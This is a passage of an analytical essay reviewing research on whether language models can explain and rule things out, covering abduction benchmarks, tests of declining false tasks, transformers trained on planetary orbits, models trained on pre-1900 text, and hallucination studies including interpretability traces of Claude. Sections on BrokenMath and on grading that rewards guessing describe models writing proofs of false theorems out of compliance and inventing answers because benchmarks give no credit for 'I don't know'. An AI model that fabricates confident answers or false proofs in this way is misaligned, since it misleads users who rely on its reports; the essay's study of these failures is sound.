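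The models did better when the judges compared explanations instead of marking them right or wrong. When the task was to explain an unlikely outcome, GPT-5.4's explanations beat those written by paid volunteers in 84.0% of comparisons, and beat an improved set of those human explanations in 61.5%. The choice of measure also mattered most on this kind of task. DeepSeek-V3.2 came first when explanations were scored by similarity to the reference text.

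Salimi and colleagues also pooled accuracy figures from three earlier studies. Median accuracy was about 80% for deduction, 42.5% for abduction and 28.8% for induction. The gap fits the essay's view of what machines lack, but it partly reflects the difficulty of the test sets, which differed between the three kinds of reasoning.

Abe, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models*, controlled for this by building both tests from the same sentences. In their standard example, taken from Peirce, all the things that were in the bag are white, and these balls are white. The abductive answer is that the balls were in the bag, which would explain their colour but does not follow from it. The deductive version swaps the last two statements, so the premise is that the balls were in the bag and the answer is that they are white. There were 216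 problems of each kind, each with a statement, its negation and "neither" as the possible answers, so guessing would give 33.3%.

| Model | Abduction, no examples | Deduction, no examples | Abduction, eight examples | Deduction, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 31.0% | 33.8% | 29.6% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4 | 41.7% | 72.2% | 28.7% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 37.5% | 43.5% | 28.7% | 49.5% |
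| Llama 3 (70 billion) | 37.0% | 53.2% | 75.5% | 84.7% |

Every model did worse on abduction, with or without worked examples in the prompt. Most of the drop came from the 108 abduction problems whose correct answer was "neither". Without examples, GPT-4 got none of them right, though it solved more than 80% of the others.

In all 108 of those problems, one of the two rejected options follows logically from the premises, which makes the failure less striking. In one problem, everything made in a certain restaurant is spicy, and these cakes were made there. It follows that the cakes are spicy, but their being spicy doesn't explain why they were made in that restaurant, so the correct answer is "neither". A model that picked the option that follows had made a valid deduction where an explanation was required. Confusing the two is a real error, and the distinction between them is central to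 the essay, but a model that makes this error may still be able to find explanations.

The set-up was also unfavourable to the models. The paper appeared in March 2026, but its models date from 2023 and 2024, and Abe and colleagues limited each answer to 10 tokens, which left no room for written reasoning. After seeing eight examples, the larger Llama model got 63% of the "neither" problems right. For that model at least, much of the trouble seems to have been in understanding the question.

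### Ruling out answers and refusing false tasks

Tests of whether a model can choose "neither" come closest to the essay's requirement that an intelligent system say what could not be the case, because choosing "neither" means rejecting every other option.

In *It's Not Easy Being Wrong* (2023), Nishant Balepur and colleagues gave models questions with two options and asked them to find the wrong one, which is logically the same task as finding the right one. GPT-3.5, LLaMA-2 and Falcon all did worse at finding the wrong option, and the two methods often led to different answers to the same question. If a model consistently distinguished the true option from the false one, its answer should not have depended on which one it was asked to find.

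In *None of the Others* (2025), Eva Sánchez Salido and colleagues replaced the correct option in exam questions with "none of the other answers". A model could no longer succeed by recognising a familiar answer and had to reject each remaining option. Accuracy fell by an average of 57% on MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, with losses from 10% to 93% across models. o3-mini was the most accurate model overall, but a version of DeepSeek-R1 lost less accuracy. The size of the drop suggests that recognition accounts for much of a typical exam score. Some of the drop might instead come from models avoiding "none" as an answer, since exam writers often use that option as filler.

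Sometimes a model should reject the question itself. For *AbstentionBench* (2025), Polina Kirichenko and colleagues at Meta collected questions with no good answer, including problems with a missing quantity and questions based on a false assumption. They tested 20 models and found that training for reasoning made models worse at declining to answer, by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. One likely cause is the training described earlier, in which a program rewards the model for a correct final answer. If every training problem has an answer, the model is never rewarded for reporting that there is none.

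Mathematics offers the clearest version, because a false theorem has no correct proof. Suppose someone asks a model to prove that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n, starting from 0. The formula gives primes for n = 0 to 39, so a model that checks only the first few cases will find nothing wrong. But n = 40 gives 40 × 40 + 40 + 41 = 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Any supposed proof must therefore contain an error, and the model should refuse and give the counterexample.

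*BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) tests whether models will try to prove a false statement when asked to. It takes problems from mathematics competitions held that year, which limits contamination, and alters them so that the statements to prove are false but plausible. GPT-5 did best, but it still produced a supposed proof of the false statement 29% of the time. A system incapable by design of telling the possible from the impossible could not pick out false statements as often as GPT-5 did. Yet a mathematician who "proved" three in ten of the false theorems they were given would not be trusted to prove true ones unless someone checked the proofs.

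Models may fail these tests more from compliance than from ignorance. A request to prove something presupposes that it is true, and developers train chatbots to do what users ask. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving a model the same statement twice, once with an instruction to prove it and once with a neutral question about whether it is true. If the model rejects the statement only when asked the neutral question, it was able to recognize that the statement was false but wrote the proof anyway.

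### What to compare the scores with

Low scores support the critique only if people who can explain things would score higher, and researchers often omit that comparison or do it badly. Vittoria Dentella and colleagues (2024) found that models understood English statements meant to be simple less well than people did. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025) argues that the earlier study's design and scoring overestimated the people and underestimated the models. The statements were in fact quite challenging. GPT-4o could match either ordinary speakers or experts in judging whether sentences were grammatical, depending on how the prompt described the task. A researcher's choice of prompt and comparison group can therefore shift the result in either direction.

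WhatIfBench has no human baseline. Human judges graded some answers, but no people wrote answers for GPT-5.4 to grade, so it is unclear whether a score of 64.6 is poor. A historian asked about a world without smartphones might also leave gaps between cause and effect. Likewise, few adults could add ten-digit numbers in base 7 without paper, but this does not mean they cannot reason about numbers.

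Contamination can inflate a model's successes in these comparisons but cannot explain its failures. The questions in WhatIfBench came from public sites such as Quora and Worldbuilding Stack Exchange, where people had often discussed them at length. Wang and colleagues reworded the questions, but a model could still have read the discussions. That possibility makes a good answer weaker evidence that the model worked out the consequences itself. It also makes the causal gaps more significant, since the missing links may have been in the training text.

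## Experiments in which a model must find the law behind the data

A language model that has read about gravity can state Newton's law without having worked it out. To rule this out, researchers can train a network only on observations and then check whether it has found the law behind them. Planetary orbits suit this test because astronomers could predict them before anyone could explain them.

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus. An astronomer who knows the ellipse and the planet's pace along it can say where Mars will be next year. Isaac Newton later proposed that any two bodies attract each other with a force

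F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Combined with Newton's laws of motion, this formula yields Kepler's ellipses, but it also covers cases nobody has observed. If the sun had twice its mass and the earth circled it at the same distance, a year would last about 258 days (365 divided by √2). The law also rules out some motions. A planet released at rest near the sun could not hang there, because the sun's pull would make it fall.

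### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer would get from Kepler to Newton:

1. They used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems and recorded the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals.
2. They split each coordinate into 7,000 bins, treated each bin as a token, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next token.
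3. They fine-tuned the trained network on a small number of positions labelled with the force on the planet.
4. They had the network predict the force at other positions, and a program searched for a formula that fitted those predictions.

Fine-tuning on so little data shows what the network learned in earlier training, because countless laws fit a handful of forces and the network must rely on that training to extrapolate. If it already represents distances and masses, it should extrapolate much as a physicist would.

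The network predicted orbits very accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. Its predictions scored above 0.9999 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A hundred steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousand times lower than that of a baseline that assumed the planet had not moved.

Vafa and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on the true forces at 1% of the positions in our solar system, and many of the forces it predicted for the remaining positions had the wrong size or direction. They then fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and ran the formula search on five random samples of its predictions, each of which they called a galaxy.

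| Sample | Formula that best fitted the network's predictions |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | F ∝ m₁m₂/r² |
| Galaxy 1 | F ∝ (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | F ∝ cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | F ∝ cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas do not contain the distance. The one for Galaxy 2 cannot vary by more than a factor of 1.9, whatever the masses. The simulated orbits ranged in size from 0.3 to 42 times the distance between the earth and the sun, and Newton's force falls by a factor of 19,600 over that range.

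All five samples came from the same fine-tuned network, so the result shows that no single simple law describes its predictions, not that it contains five laws of gravity. If the predictions follow no simple formula, the search will return whichever odd formula happens to fit each sample best. The search itself works, because it recovered Newton's law all five times from a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

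A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so a record of positions gives almost no clue to it. Since the force depends on that mass, the comparison might be unfair to the network. Vafa and colleagues tried to correct for this. In the test on our solar system, they rescaled the forces so that the largest on each planet was 1, which removes the masses from the problem. In the formula test, they gave the network two labelled points from every test system. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies move visibly and their masses can be inferred from the motion. The search then returned F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which is still wrong.

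Their experiments with Othello suggest what such networks learn instead. They took a network trained to predict moves and fine-tuned it to reproduce the whole board. It often got squares wrong, but the legal moves on its faulty board frequently matched those on the real one. It had apparently kept as much of the board as it needed to predict the next move. The earlier Othello experiment showed that altering a network's internal board changed its predictions, and this result adds that the internal board a network relies on can be incomplete. Training on moves still helped with other questions about the board. A transformer with that training correctly identified which colour had more pieces 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one without it.

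### Chatbots on the same problem

These were small networks trained on numbers or lists of moves. Newton's law appears many times in a chatbot's training data, so Vafa and colleagues tested whether three reasoning models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) would use the law when nobody mentioned it. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun at the point (0, 0), along with an "outcome" for ten of them, and asked it to predict the remaining outcomes. The prompt did not say that the outcomes were forces.

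Within one solar system the masses stay the same, so the force times the squared distance is constant, and one labelled point is enough to calculate the force at all the others. In the printed example, the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01) when the outcome is 0.0000291. The squared distance is 728.3, and the product is about 0.0212. At the final position, (−20.28, −15.66), the squared distance is 656.5, so the outcome should be 0.0212/656.5, or about 0.0000323.

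Most of the models' answers were poor, and the formula search did not recover Newton's law from any of them. So a model that can state a law can still fail to apply it, which supports the distinction between what a model states and what it relies on. But the test covered only five solar systems, and better models have since been released. It also combined two tasks, recognising that the outcomes were forces and calculating hundreds of values. A second version of the prompt that said the outcomes were forces would have shown which task caused the poor answers.

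One of the researchers said in MIT's article about the study, *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, that they were asking only whether models have made Newton's step "so far", not whether they ever could.

### Changing the design of the network

*From Kepler to Newton*, a February 2026 paper by Liu, Sanborn and colleagues at Stanford University, traced the failure to particular design choices, starting with the 7,000 bins. Each bin is a separate token, and before training the network has no information that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. It has to learn the map of space from examples. Liu and colleagues examined the network that Vafa's team had released and found that its internal map matched the true coordinates only roughly (0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect). A circular orbit appeared as fuzzy clumps. A network that cannot measure distance accurately is unlikely to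 find a law that depends on distance.

In a simpler test with waves in one dimension, they measured how the quality of the map depends on the number of bins V and the number of training tokens D:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

R² measures how well the map matches the true coordinates. By this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

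The simplest remedy is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. But small errors build up as the network feeds its own predictions back in, and the simulated planet soon crashes into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues prevented this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to predict from imperfect input. With the right amount of noise, these networks predicted orbits better than networks that used tokens.

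They still did not learn Newton's law. Given 100 past positions, the network fitted an ellipse and continued it, as Kepler might have done. Its activations encoded the ellipse's length, width and orientation almost perfectly (0.998), but the force only approximately (about 0.9). When the network could see only the two most recent positions, its activations encoded the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse only approximately.

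Two positions are enough because of the form of Newton's equations. Over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

Without the last term, the planet would continue in a straight line. For example, suppose a planet is in a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where the sun's pull at that distance is also 1, and the time step is 0.2. The planet was at (0.980, −0.199) one step ago and is now at (1, 0). Moving in a straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). The sun's pull reduces the first coordinate by 1 × 0.2² = 0.04, so the planet arrives at (0.980, 0.199), which matches the true orbit to three decimal places. Two points give a network hardly any curve to extrapolate, and computing the pull is a direct way to predict the next position.

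This is good evidence that a transformer trained only to predict can learn to represent a force, and that its design affects whether it does. But every star in Liu's simulations had the same mass. Two positions are enough to calculate how fast a planet is moving, but a third is needed to measure how far its path has bent, and therefore how strongly its star attracts it. If the stars had different masses, as in Vafa's data, a network limited to two positions could not predict the next one. So this "Newtonian" network has learned how gravity changes with distance from a star of one mass, and it cannot predict how long a year would last if that star were twice as heavy.

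The researchers also knew what they were looking for. They chose a context of two because Newton's equations call for it, and they found the force by searching the activations for it. The network did not output a law, and the researchers did not repeat Vafa's test by fine-tuning the network on a few forces to see how it would extrapolate. Other programs have recovered the law, but with more help. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which a network found Newton's law of gravitation after its designers had built in his laws of motion.

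Networks with longer contexts predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A developer choosing between the two networks by prediction error would therefore have rejected the Newtonian one. This supports Chomsky and his co-authors on one point, since better prediction did not bring the network closer to an explanation. But the experiment also counts against their claim that such systems are incapable "by design", because a change in design produced the representation of force.

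### Whether a language model could have made Einstein's jump

In the orbit experiments, the data contained the law. Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that the greatest discoveries do not start from data in this way. He thinks language models have mastered induction (finding patterns in data) and are quickly mastering deduction (deriving consequences from premises), but are "structurally incapable" of the abduction that produces new premises. The title refers to a diagram by Albert Einstein, in which a scientist jumps from experience to axioms and then deduces consequences from them.

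Zahavy's example is Einstein's theory of general relativity, completed in 1915. When Einstein began work on it in 1907, observations gave him little reason to replace Newton's theory. The one known anomaly was a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce, and might have added Vulcan instead of revising Newton's account of space and time.

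Einstein instead started by imagining someone falling from a roof, who would feel no gravity. Conversely, inside a closed box that a rocket accelerates through empty space, released objects all seem to fall to the floor at the same rate, as they do on earth. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same thing, which physicists call the equivalence principle. Zahavy regards this as the jump, and attributes it to Einstein's ability to simulate a physical sensation that a model trained on text has never had.

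Zahavy thinks that a current language model, given Einstein's physical assumptions, could plausibly derive general relativity and catch errors like the one that delayed Einstein by two years. Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close to the right equations by 1913, but wrongly decided that these did not reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak.

The argument about prediction errors is strong against a system that changes its theory only when its predictions fail, but weaker against a trained language model, which can also look for conflicts between theories. Zahavy finds it plausible that a model could notice that the constant speed of light in Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism conflicts with Newton's absolute time. He also classes proposing a field theory of gravity, modelled on Maxwell's, as deduction. Many physicists would call that step creative, so his claim about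 abduction is narrower than it first appears.

It is also doubtful that the equivalence principle requires sensation. In Newton's theory, a body's inertial mass mᵢ determines how hard it is to accelerate, and its gravitational mass m_g determines how strongly gravity pulls it. A falling body therefore obeys

mᵢa = m_g g

Experiments had shown that inertial and gravitational mass agree to about one part in a billion, so every body falls with the same acceleration, a = g. In a box that accelerates upwards at g, a released object also approaches the floor with acceleration g, whatever its mass. Einstein took this match, which was a coincidence in Newton's theory, to be a fact about gravity. A reasoner could in principle notice the match by comparing equations. Einstein reported that words played no role in his thinking, but that is only evidence of how one physicist worked, and there may be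 other ways to reach the result.

Zahavy ran no experiment to check whether a model could take this step. He cites Vafa's study as evidence that networks find flawed models of the world, but Liu's results show that this can depend heavily on design. He also mentions ARC-AGI, puzzles in which the solver must infer a hidden rule from two to five examples, and he accepts that solving one requires an abductive leap. By his own account, then, a language model that solves these puzzles is capable of some abduction. His remaining claim is that it cannot imagine the right physical scene.

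Zahavy proposes giving AI systems interactive simulations, such as DeepMind's Genie, in which they could cut the lift's cable and see what happens. Vafa's experiment suggests that a simulator trained on recordings might show convincing motion without containing the right law, and a thought experiment inside it could then mislead. Such simulators also learn by predicting, so if they can supply what language models lack, the obstacle is the kind of data rather than training on prediction. This differs from the 2023 essay's diagnosis. Zahavy limits his proposal to the physical sciences, so AI's mathematical discoveries of 2026 do not settle the matter.

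### Models that have read only old texts

One way to test the claim is to withhold a discovery from a model and see whether the model can make it. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed such a test at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report based on a Nature article. Developers would train a language model only on knowledge from before 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity.

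A training cut-off before 1907 would test Zahavy's claim better than one of 1911. Einstein published an early form of the equivalence principle in 1907, so a model with the later cut-off could have that jump in its training data. If Zahavy is right that the rest was largely deduction, the model might pass without any abduction.

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, chose 1900 as the cutoff for a model called Machina Mirabilis. He trained one version on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900 and then on physics texts, according to his model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*. Finally, he used reinforcement learning on observations that 19th-century physics cannot explain, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. He also gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about the lift.

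Zhang reports that the model once suggested that light breaks up into a large number of independent pulses. This comes close to Einstein's 1905 idea that light arrives in packets, or quanta. But Einstein also said that the energy of each packet is proportional to the light's frequency, which explains why dim violet light can release electrons from a metal when bright red light cannot. The model's remark lacks that relation, so it does not explain the effect. Most of the model's attempts failed, and it tended to imitate the phrasing of old physics books.

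The prompts contained substantial hints. Hla chose the puzzling observations knowing which ones had led to new physics, and the lift scenario contains most of the equivalence principle. The failures are more telling because the model could not complete the step even with these hints. But a success would have shown only that the model could explain an anomaly, not that it could recognise which anomalies matter.

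*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a larger model with a later cut-off. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. It cannot be used for Hassabis's test because its training text could include general relativity, but its developers suggest later discoveries as targets, including Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. That paper would be a good choice because Turing proved in it that no mechanical procedure can decide every question in formal logic.

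So far they have reported simpler tests. They measured talkie's surprisal on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events and found that it rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. They also gave models trained on pre-1931 text some example programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and asked them to write new ones. These models had 100 attempts at each problem but did far worse than models trained on the web. Their correct programs were all either single lines or small changes to an example.

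In the most interesting case, the model saw a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter along the alphabet. It wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests the model understands inverse functions. It may understand them, but a model with a 1% chance of making this change by luck on each attempt would have a 63% chance of making it at least once in 100 attempts. The result would be more convincing if the model reversed several functions on most attempts.

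### Later text in the training data

These tests depend on keeping later knowledge out of the model, which has proved difficult. When someone asked talkie who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin D. Roosevelt, who was first elected in 1932, and listed several of his laws, two with wrong dates. Zhang reports that talkie could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. Later text can get in because archives misdate some documents, and a scan of an old book may include a modern introduction. In the model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, Hla acknowledges that the standard base model's training data included some text from after 1900, and describes a separate version built from more strictly selected data.

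Such leaks, like contamination in the question-answering tests, cast doubt only on successes. If a model trained on text up to 1900 wrote down the equations of general relativity, its developers would first have to show that no later text containing them was in the training data.

### Missing capacity or small models

The network in Vafa's experiment trained on 20 billion tokens and predicted orbits almost perfectly, so a shortage of data is not a convincing explanation for its failure. More orbits would have given it few errors to correct, which fits Zahavy's argument about missing errors. In Liu's study, changing the form of the input and the length of the context changed the outcome, which suggests that the failure came from the set-up rather than from a general limit of transformers.

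For the models trained on old texts, size is a much better explanation. Qwen2.5, one of the models in the studies of impossible languages, trained on roughly 70 times as many tokens as talkie and 800 times as many as Hla's model. A model this small might fail at relativity because it cannot follow a long argument in physics, even one that someone else had worked out.

Levine and colleagues built a control that could help separate these explanations. It is a "modern twin" of talkie, with the same design and amount of computation, but trained on text from the web. The twin does better than talkie on tests of knowledge, though removing questions that make no sense for 1930 closes about half the gap. The two perform similarly on basic language and arithmetic. Researchers could ask the twin to work out what the lift experiment implies in a case its training text does not discuss. If it can't,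 then talkie's failure to discover anything comparable would be little evidence about abduction.

Nearly every physicist of 1907 knew that all bodies fall at the same rate, but only Einstein is known to have drawn the equivalence principle from it. Hassabis's test would therefore have shown a capacity to explain in almost none of them. Passing the test would be strong evidence that a model can find a new explanation, but a model that fails could still be as good as most scientists.

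Larger models would make the failures more informative, but there may not be enough old text to train them. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the first ChatGPT. A fair test of general relativity requires an earlier cut-off, which would leave less text.

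## What hallucinations show about reasoning inside the model

Language models make basic factual mistakes. They invent birthdays, dissertation titles and references, and write them as fluently as they write facts. Some critics infer that nothing inside a model rules anything out, because a process that could tell true from false would have stopped the false sentence. This would fit the 2023 essay's claim that a program can learn both that the earth is flat and that it is round.

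The inference works only if no other account explains hallucinations equally well. There are at least two rival accounts, and the three lead to different predictions.

| Account | What happens in a hallucination | What researchers should find |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | The model writes whatever usually follows such words | Nothing inside the model separates errors from correct answers, and no intermediate result affects what it writes |
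| Missing knowledge and a reward for guessing | The model lacks the fact and guesses, because its training favoured guessing | Errors concentrate on rare facts and become less common when guessing is costly |
| A check that misfires | A mechanism that normally holds back unsupported answers fails | Researchers can locate the mechanism, and can cause or prevent a hallucination by altering it |

A single error can have both of the last two causes, because a model that lacks a fact guesses only if no check stops it.

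### Facts that appear only once

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

They argue that pretraining would lead to such errors even if every sentence in the training text were true. Their proof compares writing a valid statement with judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can be used as a judge: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible false statements. The judge then faces a test made up half of true statements and half of randomly chosen false ones. If V is the number of valid statements, the theorem reads:

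error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − V/E − δ

The last term, δ, measures calibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the share of real text those statements make up. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because otherwise rescaling the model's probabilities alone could lower its average surprisal.

If the training text never mentions a person's birthday, a model might give each of 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. One date is right and 364 are wrong, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date falls just below it, so the model classifies them all as wrong, including the right one. Since the right date makes up half of the test, the model misclassifies half of it. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The theorem then gives an error rate in writing of at least 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's actual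 error rate, 364/365, is also 99.73%.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this situation arises using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in a text are about people whose birthday appears there only once. Then about 20% of further birthday statements from the same source will be about people whose birthday has not appeared. A calibrated model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Corrections lower this bound to about 18% for 100 million training examples. Models rarely make mistakes about Einstein's birthday or the capitals of countries, which appear many times.

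These errors are poor evidence about reasoning, because nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other facts. A careful historian would admit to not knowing it. The mathematics also leaves open whether a false statement conflicts with anything the model could have worked out. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the framework had no notion of truth and counted a statement as a fact if it belonged to the source of the training text. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it stated a true law of physics that Wikipedia lacked.

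The theorem also does not make hallucination inevitable. It applies to calibrated models, and further training can change a model's calibration. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise wrote "I don't know" would never hallucinate. OpenAI's *why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the work, likewise says that a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain.

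### The reward for guessing

Developers train chatbots further after pretraining, partly to reduce such errors. Kalai and colleagues largely blame the remaining errors on how the field grades models. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The table compares this kind of grading with a scheme that deducts three points for each wrong answer.

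| Chance that the guess is right | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, 3-point penalty | Score for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 | 0 |

When wrong answers aren't penalized, even a wild guess has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. The penalty makes guessing worthwhile only if the guess is more than 75% likely to be right.

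In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a version of the work published in Nature, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models of 2025 on SimpleQA. This benchmark has 4,326 short factual questions, such as in which years Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. They also tried a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice, compares the answers and declines if they disagree. The error rates below are each model's accuracy minus its score with a one-point penalty.

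| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Correct with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

These error rates are from obscure questions, so they are probably much higher than in ordinary use. Newer models may also differ. Claude declined to answer far more often than the others, but when it answered, it was wrong about as often as GPT-5 (45% and 47%).

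The safeguard removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from the first three models and a third of Claude's, but it also removed between 8% and 27% of the correct ones. An invented answer may read as fluently as a correct one, but it is less likely to come up again when someone repeats the question. This fits the guessing account well and is evidence against the idea that models produce truths and falsehoods in exactly the same way.

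Every model scored higher under a one-point penalty when it was told about the penalty. Grok 4 improved most, from 0.02 to 0.22. With a penalty of three or nine points, however, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question.

The experiment changed the instructions and the grading, not the training. To show that right-or-wrong grading causes models to hallucinate, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models under different grading schemes and compare them.

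### From Dallas to Austin

Finding out whether a model uses intermediate results requires looking at its computation, because error rates cannot show this. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues did so in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a second network to imitate parts of Claude using 30 million features, units that often respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas. For a given prompt, they traced how features strengthened or weakened one another to produce the answer. Since the trace describes the imitation, they then altered the corresponding activity in Claude and checked whether its answer changed as they expected from the trace.

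When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude correctly answered "Austin". In the trace, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to favour "Austin". This suggests that Claude had not simply memorised a similar sentence. The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, and Claude answered "Sacramento". When they suppressed the Dallas features instead, it named other state capitals.

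The first account in the table cannot easily explain this, because a memorised sentence about Dallas would not end in "Sacramento" when someone replaces Texas with California. Claude's answer depended on an intermediate result that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, although the trace also showed a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin. Still, combining two stored facts is modest reasoning, and it involves no explanation.

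A medical example comes closer. The prompt described a woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. When asked which other symptom to check for, Claude suggested visual disturbances. The trace showed features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never mentioned, and for a rival diagnosis, a disorder of the gallbladder or bile ducts. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, Claude instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, a common symptom of the rival condition.

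So Claude had represented two possible explanations before it began its answer, and its question depended on which one was stronger. That is hard to reconcile with the view of Floridi and colleagues that only the output resembles abduction. But these were textbook symptoms, and in another case, where Claude suggested asking a man with signs of heart trouble about chest pain, the researchers could not tell from the trace whether it was comparing diagnoses.

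Claude can also plan ahead, even though it writes one token at a time. In a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before Claude began the second line. When the researchers inserted a different planned word into 25 poems, Claude ended the line with that word in 70% of cases. They found signs of planning in only about half the poems they examined.

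These examples are all selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples show that such mechanisms exist in one model, but not how often it uses them. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, add that the features belong to the imitation, and two networks can behave alike without having the same parts. They still treat the Dallas experiment as the best available standard, because the original model produced the predicted answer.

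### A check that responds to familiar names

Lindsey and colleagues also looked for what stops Claude from hallucinating. They asked it which sport Michael Batkin plays. Claude did not recognise the name and replied that it could find no definite record of such a person. When they had the same model continue the phrase "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the conversation format, it wrote "Pickleball".

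The trace suggests this is because a group of "can't answer" features is active by default in conversations with a user, and unfamiliar names strengthen it. Features that respond to well-known people or topics suppress it. If the question is about Michael Jordan, the familiar name switches off the default refusal and Claude answers "Basketball".

The researchers could make Claude hallucinate by intervening in this mechanism. When they activated the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, Claude named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features during the question about Jordan, it sometimes wrote a word such as "Hypothetical" instead of a sport.

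A hallucination that the researchers had not induced followed the same pattern. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude gave the title of a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because Claude recognised his name. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Claude declined to answer. It also declined, without any intervention, when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's co-authors.

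Claude's check therefore seems to respond to whether a name is familiar, which is an imperfect sign of whether Claude has the particular fact. If so, hallucinations should be common for people whose names a model recognizes but about whom it has few facts. The check can also fail in the other direction. Researchers writing in Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series on the inner workings of models, found that having a model role-play as a child strengthened its "I don't know" features even when it had the answer.

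The mechanism is only partly understood. The researchers had to make large changes to get clear effects, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Claude refuse the question about Jordan.

This check also does less than Chomsky and his co-authors ask for. Claude declined to name Batkin's sport because it lacked information, not because it had ruled out any sport. To judge that something could not be the case, a model needs a reason against it, and not recognising a name isn't one. The discovery counters the claim that nothing inside a model holds back unsupported statements, but it does not show that the model recognises impossibility. Even this limited check appears to come from later training, since the model guessed freely when it was only continuing text.

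### Adding one way and describing another

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59 without writing any steps. The trace showed two main paths working in parallel:

- One estimated the size of the sum and arrived at roughly 92.
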